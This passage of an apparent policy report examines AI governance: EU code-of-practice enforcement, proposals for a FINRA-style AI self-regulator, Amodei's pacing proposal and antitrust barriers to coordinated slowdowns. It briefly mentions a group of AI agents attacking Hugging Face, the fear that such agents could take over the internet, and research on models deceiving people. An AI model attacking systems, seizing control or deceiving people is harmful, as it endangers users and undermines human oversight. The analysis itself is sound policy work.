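The Act applies equally to Meta and Google. A company that has not signed the code must find other adequate ways to comply and report them to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must also explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's one by one. It can expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what it is doing. The same applies to xAI on transparency and copyright.

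So if Meta has to compare its practices with the code, the code affects Meta even though it refused to sign, and Meta pays for the paperwork. Nemitz and Oueslati add that American courts might treat a refusal to follow the code as negligence if a model caused harm, though no court has tested that idea.

For the first year this pressure was mostly theoretical, because the duties applied from August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

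Signatories got some leniency as well as less paperwork. The Commission promised to focus on whether they follow the code, and to assume good faith if they could not carry out every measure immediately. According to Tech Policy Press, officials first proposed such a grace period in private meetings with developers. The Commission could offer this inducement without giving anything up or changing the code's text, but other participants had no say in it.

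### Settling the meaning later

In February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, to make sure companies apply the code consistently. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) described the taskforce's job as helping signatories carry out their commitments before enforcement. The taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, two weeks before enforcement began.

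The agenda included the clauses that let a company relax its safeguards because of what a rival has released, a matter the Frontier Model Forum had left open. The AI Office told the companies that they should use these "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. That does not settle what counts as exceptional. But the Forum could only list its members' six positions, whereas the AI Office can tell a company that its clause is too generous and, since August, act on that judgment.

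The taskforce also discussed how companies should tell copyright holders about the programs they use to collect training data. Such discussions give terms such as "appropriate" a practical meaning. The group includes the companies and the regulator, but not the authors or rights groups who took part in the drafting. Meta is not a member either, so it gave up a chance to influence rules that the AI Office may well apply to it.

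The AI Office must review the code at least every two years. If it wants to change the text, it has to ask signatories to sign the new version, and they are free to refuse. A much stricter version could therefore lose companies that signed the first.

### The drafting method or the law?

The code took 283 days from the opening session to publication, while EN 18286, the quickest of the main AI Act standards, took 37 months. The comparison favors the code because its drafters, unlike JTC 21, started after the Act was final. A standard also has to be precise enough for an assessor to check, and the code often isn't. Even so, the code's drafters did not have to wait for thirty-four national bodies, and an unhappy participant could not hold up a draft.

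Whether the method or the legal duty deserves the credit is easier to judge with two other bodies in view.

| | The members agree on the text | Others finalise the text and each company decides whether to sign |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty applies anyway | JTC 21: one standard in force after 41 months, most still unfinished | Code of practice: 283 days, four risks that providers of the most advanced models must assess |
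| No legal duty | Frontier Model Forum: 20 months to an agreement on sharing information, no common threshold | Seoul commitments: signed six months after the first summit, each company chooses its dangers and thresholds |

The two texts in the right-hand column were both finished quickly, though only one had a law behind it, so the drafting method probably explains most of the speed. JTC 21 worked under the same Act and was slow. The legal duty better explains the code's content and signatures. Companies were also free to refuse the Seoul text, and it did not oblige them to assess any particular danger. Five members of the Forum accepted outside evaluation and a common list of risks in the code within weeks of the Forum's report on how much their own frameworks differed. They had become no more alike by then, but signing was the less troublesome of two ways to obey the law.

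This comparison is suggestive at best, because it has only one case in each cell. The code also dealt with a few dozen companies, while JTC 21 dealt with a much wider range of products. But the legal duty changes what companies with poor practices gain by signing, which a drafting method could not do. Responsible Care tended to attract the more polluting firms, which wanted the reputational benefit of membership. A developer with poor safety practices gains less from signing the code, because signing exposes its framework to a regulator, and the legal duty still applies if it refuses.

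All of this depends on how the AI Office treats Meta. If Meta has to produce a detailed comparison with the code and answer repeated requests for information, the other companies will be glad they signed. If Meta sends in a short description of its own practices and hears nothing more, the other companies will notice, and any of them can withdraw.

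## The plan for a self-regulator on the model of FINRA

Meta can refuse to sign the EU code, but it still has to obey the law behind it. No American federal law requires a developer to test a model before release, so a company in the United States can ignore a common rule it dislikes. Several proposals in 2026 called for closing this gap with a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members while a government agency supervises it. They were usually based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. By the autumn, plans for a supervised body had stalled, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning their own body without a supervisor.

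### How FINRA works

A firm that trades securities for the American public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, and in nearly all cases must also join FINRA. FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers advertise and what they may recommend to a customer. It examines firms and can fine or suspend them. A firm can appeal a penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The industry funds FINRA, mostly through fees.

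FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, too many for each to have a seat. Voting separately, small firms elect three of the industry governors, medium-sized firms one and large firms three. Small firms far outnumber the others and could win all of those seven seats in a single election, so separate voting protects large firms as well as small ones.

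FINRA submits its rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and then approves or rejects them. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them. If the SEC does not decide within the legal time limit, which is 240 days at most, the proposed rule counts as approved, so the SEC cannot block a rule by doing nothing.

Membership was voluntary when FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began in 1939. But federal law allowed the association to bar its members from giving outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another, which made staying out expensive. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. A developer that trains its own models needs no such discount from its rivals, so an AI body would need another way to make membership worthwhile.

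### From the first proposals to a draft order

Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April 2026. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation. Google adopted the FINRA structure and called its version a "FARO". OpenAI wanted to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes its plan as a call for a durable national framework and a stronger CAISI. Anthropic proposed financial criteria for deciding which companies the rules should cover.

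The companies had a reason to want rules that summer. After Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. The status quo therefore no longer gave these two companies complete freedom, because officials might stop a release without warning. A company in that position may prefer a demanding rule that it knows in advance. Meta had less reason to accept such a rule if it did not expect the same treatment.

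In a personal essay published in July, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work, proposed a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The industry would fund the body and the federal government would supervise it. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the essay on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, so the essay was not a response to that news.

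He stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and remains chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He said he would devote more time to policy. That may help his proposal, though he probably now has less power to commit Google to it.

Days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. Unnamed people told The Information, a technology publication, that the White House had also drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator.

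Accounts of why the order stalled differ slightly. Stan reports that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, written for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 李 summarizes The Information's reporting and blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both may be true, since the two men's opposition could have influenced officials. But both accounts rely on The Information's unnamed sources, so they don't confirm each other.

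Zuckerberg has publicly rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Huang had a commercial interest in protecting Nvidia's chip sales.

Leaving out the least willing companies can help a club agree, but it helps less when the club also needs the government's authority. Neither Zuckerberg nor Huang had to vote on the plan, but the President had to sign the order. That made him a veto player, so anyone who could persuade him not to sign could stop the plan.

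After the order stalled, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved, again according to unnamed sources. The request was manageable if "the industry" meant only those three. If it also included Meta and Nvidia, the request came close to a unanimity rule, and companies that preferred no regulator could prevent one by continuing to disagree. The request also removed a reason to compromise. Developers accepted the EU code partly because a legal duty would have applied without it, but the US government would not become more involved until they agreed.

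### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI then confirmed the talks on the record, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026).

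The details are less certain. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The name, timetable and functions all come from unnamed people, and Stan's outlet had not verified them independently.

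SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing safety commitments. That could be contentious. Companies found the Seoul pledge easy to sign largely because each could interpret it for itself.

The working group was reportedly considering people from both political parties for the leading positions, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a possible scientific adviser. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 cautions that the companies had not yet contacted all the candidates.

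SAFA resembles FINRA in its functions but would lack compulsory membership and a supervising agency, two of the main things FINRA relies on. A brokerage that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models unless customers or insurers insisted on membership.

By 4 December 2026 none of the three companies appeared to have announced a launch, though their reported target had not yet passed. As signatories of the White House accord, all three had promised to hire external auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. So they will probably choose their auditors before SAFA can certify any. If SAFA later set a qualification that one of those auditors lacked, the company that had hired it would have a reason to oppose the standard.

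The government could still decide to supervise such a body. Jay Clayton, who leads the President's AI task force, used to chair the SEC and so knows how the agency oversees FINRA. But he has argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The *Wall Street Journal* reports that the task force's charter also warns against overregulation. The task force's 120-day review should end in February 2027, and SAFA may already exist by then.

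### What the founders had not settled

In September the companies had not decided who would count as a frontier developer, who could join, whether SAFA would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI. No one had set out its enforcement powers either. Each choice would suit some developers better than others.

| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as frontier? | A low threshold makes smaller rivals pay for tests that the founders can easily afford | A high threshold lets rivals just below it release models without delay |
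| Who may join? | If only the founders belong, they can agree faster and write rules that suit closed models | If every qualifying developer can join, Meta and others gain a say and agreement takes longer |
| Does SAFA test models? | If it does, small developers can share the cost of expert testers, but everyone must show unreleased models to a body that rivals fund | If it only sets standards, companies with large testing teams have an advantage, and a careless company can look for a lenient auditor |
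| Who does what, SAFA or CAISI? | If SAFA adds its own tests, companies that release models often face the most extra work | If SAFA relies on CAISI, companies avoid duplicate tests but may have to wait for an understaffed agency |
| How does SAFA enforce its rules? | If it can only publish failures or expel members, careful companies bear costs that others avoid | If members agree to fines by contract, the rules have more force, but a company that expects to be fined will stay out |

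The definition of "frontier" matters so much because a fixed testing cost is a heavier burden on small companies. If the required tests cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million spends 10 per cent. The start-up's model may still be dangerous, so an exemption based on revenue would protect competition but sacrifice some safety.

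Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, according to 李's summary, but SAFA's standards might apply to them once their models became capable enough. They would save money at first, but could later face tests that their competitors had written without considering how an open-weight developer works.

How the self-regulator and CAISI would divide the work depends partly on how well the government equips CAISI. Some members of the working group reportedly doubted that CAISI could keep up with the testing that frontier models need. Its director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). A private body could pay its testers more. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so fifty would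 cost $50 million a year, more than sixteen times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue.

If the founders split that bill equally among members, they would keep small companies out without an explicit rule against them. Thomas would instead charge the providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. Every developer that uses American data centres would then contribute, including foreign and open-weight ones, and no single developer could threaten to withhold the body's funding.

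### Thomas's design as a decision procedure

Thomas starts with membership, because it determines who must obey the rules and who may vote on them. Any developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) would have to join. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold one-tenth as high to identify models with systemic risk. Thomas admits that the number of operations measures the scale of training, not what a model can do.

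Developers could also plan their training to stay below the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 34 trillion tokens therefore needs 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, and leaving out 3 per cent of the text would bring the total just below the threshold. Thomas would let the supervising agency designate individual companies that are plainly avoiding the rules, and later replace the threshold with a test of capability. He gives these powers to the agency because existing members would gain from setting the boundary to suit themselves.

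Thomas wants members to elect the industry governors, with independent governors outnumbering them by two or three. If ten members each had a seat, the board would need at least 12 independent governors, making 22 seats in total. It would need only 12 seats in total if the ten members elected five governors. Elections also make it harder for one company to push through a rule that mainly hurts its rivals, because its candidate needs other members' votes. Each founding member might have its own seat at first, but elections would begin once membership passed a number set by law.

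Elections can leave a minority without a representative. If seven of the ten members keep their models closed and three publish them, the seven can fill all five industry seats when a simple majority decides each one. The regulator could reserve a seat or two for developers whose business model differs from the majority's, much as FINRA holds separate elections for firms of different sizes.

On a board of five industry and seven independent governors, a majority is seven. The independent governors can pass a rule on their own if they all agree, while the industry governors need at least two independent votes. No single company can block a rule, whereas any member could if decisions had to be unanimous. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, this design lowers decision-making costs in exchange for higher external costs to an outvoted developer, which cannot leave because membership is compulsory.

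The table follows Thomas's two main procedures from start to finish.

| Decision | Who can stop it | What this protects |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an independent governor | A nominating committee with an independent majority | The public, against candidates who are too close to the industry |
| | A majority of the industry governors | Developers, against governors they regard as hostile or incompetent |
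| | A majority of the sitting independent governors | The board's independence |
| | The supervising agency, which can veto the winner | The public, if both groups on the board make a bad choice |
| Adopting a rule | The technical staff who draft it | The technical quality of the rules |
| | A majority of the board | Members and the public, against a mistaken draft |
| | The supervising agency | The public, against rules that mainly serve the industry |
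| | The courts, if somebody sues | Anyone affected, against a rule that exceeds the law |

Each procedure has four veto points, but the staff's is weaker because they work for the board and would find it hard to refuse an instruction for long. A developer can also try to overturn a penalty by appealing to the board, the agency and a federal court.

Double approval should favour independent governors whom both sides respect. The industry governors would probably reject a campaigner who wants to ban frontier training, and the independent governors would probably reject a retired lobbyist. But the industry governors could use their veto to gain a majority on the board. If three of the seven independent governors reach the end of their terms and the industry governors reject every replacement, five industry governors face four independent ones and can pass rules without them. The agency could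 still refuse those rules. A simple safeguard would be to keep governors in office until their successors take office.

Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each wants the body to scrutinise its rivals. The rules cost members different amounts, so some company will nearly always gain from strict enforcement of a given rule. This is a reasonable answer to Hansmann's doubt that co-owners can punish one another, though companies could also agree to overlook each other's failures. For that reason, Thomas would let the agency act against developers directly and penalise the SRO for neglecting its duties.

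Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them. Their staff couldn't get the security clearances that some cyber and biological tests require, and Thomas thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. Google's June paper suggested that countries could eventually test their own companies' models and recognise one another's approvals.

### When the body writes no rule

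An SRO that dislikes regulation can satisfy the law with one set of weak rules and then write no more. Thomas wants the supervising agency to be able to request a rule on a particular subject, due by a legal deadline. If the SRO did not respond adequately, the agency could impose its own rule.

Thomas combines two existing arrangements. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the body that writes standards for the electricity grid to propose one on a given matter, but it cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas's agency could do both, but any rules it wrote would have to stay within the self-regulator's legal remit, and it would have to give reasons and allow public comment.

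The five developers want 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 weeks of testing, and a rule needs four votes. If the alternative is no rule, they can adopt anything below 8 weeks, even a few days. If the agency will impose 10 weeks when they fail to agree, the developers that want 2, 4, 6 and 8 weeks all prefer any figure between 6 and 10 to the agency's rule. No other range has four supporters, so the least they can agree on is just over 6 weeks.

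The agency's threat also changes who gains from delay. The developer that wants 12 weeks prefers the agency's 10 to anything lower, so it votes against every compromise. The developer that wants 2 weeks used to gain by waiting and now wants a quick agreement. If the decision had to be unanimous, the 12-week developer could hold out until the agency's rule applied.

All this requires an agency willing and able to write a demanding rule. If its leaders want only one week of testing, the threat achieves very little. The agency also needs staff who understand the models, so Thomas would build it from CAISI's testing operation and separate it from the standards institute that CAISI now belongs to.

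### Objections from companies outside

Cohere, a Canadian developer, has called the planned body a "cartel", according to CNA. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) quotes Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, as saying that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of AI safety. He thought the risks were real but wanted the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry. Gomez also praised President Trump for opposing self-regulation. Two weeks later, after the accord was signed, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

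Economists usually think of a cartel as a group of companies that raise prices by limiting what they sell. A body that can delay new models also limits what companies sell, even if its purpose is safety, and established developers could profit from that. Cohere competes with the founders and would probably have little influence over their rules, so it has its own interest in the argument. But it doesn't seem to object to common rules in general. In November it backed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

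Thomas answers such charges by giving independent governors a majority and an agency the final say on rules. These safeguards would make it hard for three companies to write a test that only they could pass. No agency would oversee SAFA, and its founders have published no plan for its board. Cohere's objection is therefore much stronger against SAFA than against Thomas's design.

Open-weight developers have a related complaint, because under Thomas's design companies that deploy open-weight models would follow rules written by the agency and have no part in the SRO. This would leave them without a vote but also keep competitors with closed models from writing their rules. The agency could keep a register of approved open-weight models and test them at public expense, so that small companies using the same model would not each have to pay to repeat the test.

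The company would still have to promise, under threat of a penalty, that it had not weakened the model's safeguards by training it further. That may be hard to promise honestly, because a hospital supplier that trains a model on harmless medical records can weaken the safeguards by accident and need expensive tests to find out. The register would therefore help companies that use approved models unchanged more than those that adapt them, although open weights are attractive in large part because companies can adapt them.

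### Constitutional limits and the lack of consensus

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to this kind of regulation on constitutional grounds. The general argument is that only the government may exercise government power, so Congress cannot let a private body make and enforce binding law. American courts allow private bodies to assist a government agency, but they disagree about how much control the agency must have over them.

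The main legal test of this kind of self-regulator has come from horse racing. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that gave a private authority power over the sport, because the Federal Trade Commission could do little to change the authority's rules. Congress then gave the commission power to change them, and another appeals court upheld the amended law. In 2024 the first court accepted the commission's new role in rulemaking but objected to the authority's enforcement powers. Later that year a third court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

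Thomas's design meets much of this objection by requiring the agency to approve every rule and letting it enforce the rules alongside the SRO. But he includes some of the veto points partly to satisfy judges, and they could slow a body whose main advantage is supposed to be speed. He also wants a board that the President cannot dismiss, since the President can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Critics could argue that a board with so much public power must answer to the President too. SAFA avoids the constitutional problem because it would exercise no government power, but for the same reason it could not compel anyone to join.

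Creating an ordinary regulator could also avoid the problem. Thomas concedes that Congress could let such an agency charge the industry, hire experts at market salaries and make rules quickly. He prefers an SRO because Congress has never given one agency all these advantages and would be unlikely to let civil servants earn $1 million a year. This is a prediction about Congress more than an argument for self-regulation, and a serious accident might change what Congress is willing to do.

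House Speaker Mike Johnson raised a political objection when he said the companies had "no consensus" on standards. That lack of consensus is a good reason to doubt that a voluntary body will include every company, but a weaker reason to reject a compulsory one. Congress made brokers join a self-regulator in 1983 without needing their unanimous agreement. If legislators wait until Meta and Anthropic want the same rule, they give each company a veto it does not have under the Constitution.

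Johnson's opinion matters because the Speaker largely decides which bills reach a vote in the House. A law would also need the Senate and, in practice, the President's signature. Thomas suggests starting without Congress. The President could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect it from antitrust claims. The group would submit testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that follow the guidelines, which would give developers a commercial reason to join. This plan would still depend on the President, whom Zuckerberg has reportedly advised against a shared standards body.

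## Agreeing to slow down: the pacing proposal and antitrust law

Most plans for a self-regulator would have set rules on how developers test their models. A rule on how fast they may improve those models is harder for rivals to accept, because speed is one of the main things they compete on. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked developers to try to agree on such a rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

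Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two of research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

### Three steps and their supporters

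The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, reports incidents, and examines the training process as well as finished models.
- Democratic coordination: frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
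- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Admitting evaluators was the only part of the proposal that drew a second firm commitment. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit them too and agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says all three endorsed "variations" of the proposal. None of them seems to have named a limit he would accept.

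Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang opposed the pacing proposal, as they had the plan for a federal regulator. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The American government later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small part of the global coordination Amodei wanted.

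### What a company can do alone

Anthropic could commit to embedded evaluators immediately because it didn't need anyone else to agree. Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that the evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

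A practice can also spread without an agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Amodei wrote that those companies usually took more interest in a practice after a few recruits had mentioned it. Altman matched the evaluator promise within a day, although he said OpenAI had already been discussing pacing for weeks.

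By the time of the sequel, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, because an outsider with an employee's access can also see trade secrets. Rival developers would also worry about exposing trade secrets in an inspection like INPO's.

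The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason not to offend it. The article also objects that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. That connection is less direct, since METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it makes METR a less than ideal judge of Anthropic.

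Anthropic has also slowed down a little on its own. In November Amodei proposed a legal waiting period, possibly of 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model could help to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The difference between 14 days and 60 is only a rough sign of how much less a leading company is willing to wait when its rivals don't have to, because Anthropic may have picked a modest figure to begin with and could lengthen it.

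### What a common limit has to specify

Companies that slow down together first have to agree on a measure of pace, while a company acting alone can choose any measure. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, lists three things the companies could limit: the computing power they use for training, the way they structure training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. They could also agree on capability checkpoints. For instance, if a model could break into computer systems on its own at a given success rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety tests before going further.

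Computing power is the easiest of these to count, but a limit on it weakens with time. If, within a year, better methods double what a company gets from each unit of computing power, the company can double its effective training while staying under a fixed cap. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that Amodei concedes that limits on such inputs may be "gameable". A checkpoint is closer to what people worry about, but the companies would have to agree on which capabilities matter and how to test for them. The Frontier Model Forum's members have not managed to agree on this even for thresholds that each of them could ignore.

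A limit on pace would also be hard to verify. Amodei cites the arms control agreements of the 1970s as a model for a speed limit on self-improving AI. The New Indian Express replies that those agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could see the difference, which is why Amodei considers them the key to verifying any limit on pace, but they would help only with companies that let them in.

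Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an earlier scheme of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They all resume once they have adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which rely on public pressure, a contract among the developers, a shared auditor or a legal duty. They already saw antitrust law as an obstacle.

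Under the scheme, a failed test triggers a pause, so it is clear when one begins. But one company's failure then forces its rivals to stop too, including any that had been more careful. A developer that finds something alarming also has to halt its own work and tell its competitors, which gives it a reason not to look very hard. An outside auditor would reduce that temptation.

### A leader and a follower

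A pause can help one company and hurt another even if it lasts equally long for both. In an invented example, a leader's model scores 100 on some measure of capability and improves by 4 points a month. A follower's model scores 76 and improves by 6 points a month, because catching up is easier than breaking new ground. Without a pause, the follower catches up after 12 months, and the two stay level from then on. The company with the better model earns 10 a month and the other earns 4, but when they are level, each earns 7.

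The companies consider two kinds of pause. In one, both stop immediately for three months. In the other, neither company may go above 112 points until researchers finish some safety work, which takes three months from the day the first model reaches that level. The leader reaches 112 after three months and waits three more. The follower reaches it just as the limit ends.

| Arrangement | When the follower draws level | Leader's earnings over 18 months | Follower's earnings over 18 months |
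|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 12 | 162 | 90 |
| Both stop immediately for three months | Month 15 | 171 | 81 |
| Nobody passes 112 points until the safety work is done | Month 6 | 144 | 108 |

The immediate stop protects the leader's advantage for three extra months, so the leader gains 9 at the follower's expense. Under the capability limit, the follower gains 18 at the leader's expense. Both companies might want more time for safety and still disagree about which pause to have.

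Suppose the leader values the extra safety from either pause at 12, while the less worried follower values it at 5. The follower rejects the immediate stop, which would leave it worse off by 4, and the leader rejects the capability limit, which would leave it worse off by 6. Neither pause can win unanimous support, although either would benefit the two companies by 17 in total. The leader could pay the follower between 4 and 21 to accept the immediate stop, and both would be better off. But paying a rival to slow down is very close to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

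A government faces a similar problem with a rival government. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. In that model, the danger passes if the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it runs short of chips. If the model is right, this would raise doubts about Amodei's plan, which relies heavily on export controls to stop China from catching up during a slowdown.

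### How antitrust law raises the cost of agreeing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, regardless of whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. Agreeing to slow down is legally far riskier than jointly funding safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

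Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. In 1990 it ruled against a boycott by lawyers who wanted higher fees for defending poor people, even though many thought the existing fees were far too low. AI developers could argue that customers want safer models, so a slower schedule improves the product. They would find it harder to defend a slowdown by arguing that competition between them endangers the public.

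Competitors can also break antitrust law by exchanging information. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, discussing model capabilities, training investment and release dates comes close to a violation. Yet two companies can hardly agree on a common pace without discussing these things. In the example above, they would need to know how far apart they are and how quickly the follower is catching up, which their lawyers would tell them not to share.

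The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research and later extended it to joint production and standards bodies. Courts must judge covered ventures under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government in time pays only actual damages if it loses a lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages. But the act generally does not cover agreements that restrict members' other research. It could therefore protect a joint laboratory that studies how models deceive people, but probably not a promise by each company to slow its own training.

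The act protects the organisation that writes a standard but gives no added protection to the companies that take part. To qualify, the organisation must have open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process. A body such as SAFA might not qualify if it admitted only its three founders, so they would have to accept some of JTC 21's slowness to get the protection.

The table gives a rough ranking of what developers might do together, from the least to the most risky.

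| Joint activity | Probable treatment under current law |
|---|---|
| Sharing technical warnings about jailbreaks and attacks | Low risk if they leave out commercial information |
| Paying for safety research together | Rule of reason, with possible protection from triple damages |
| Writing common tests that each company uses on its own schedule | Rule of reason, with more risk if the tests shut out competitors |
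| Exchanging training plans and release dates | High risk |
| Agreeing to train more slowly or release later | Highest risk, possibly illegal per se |

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

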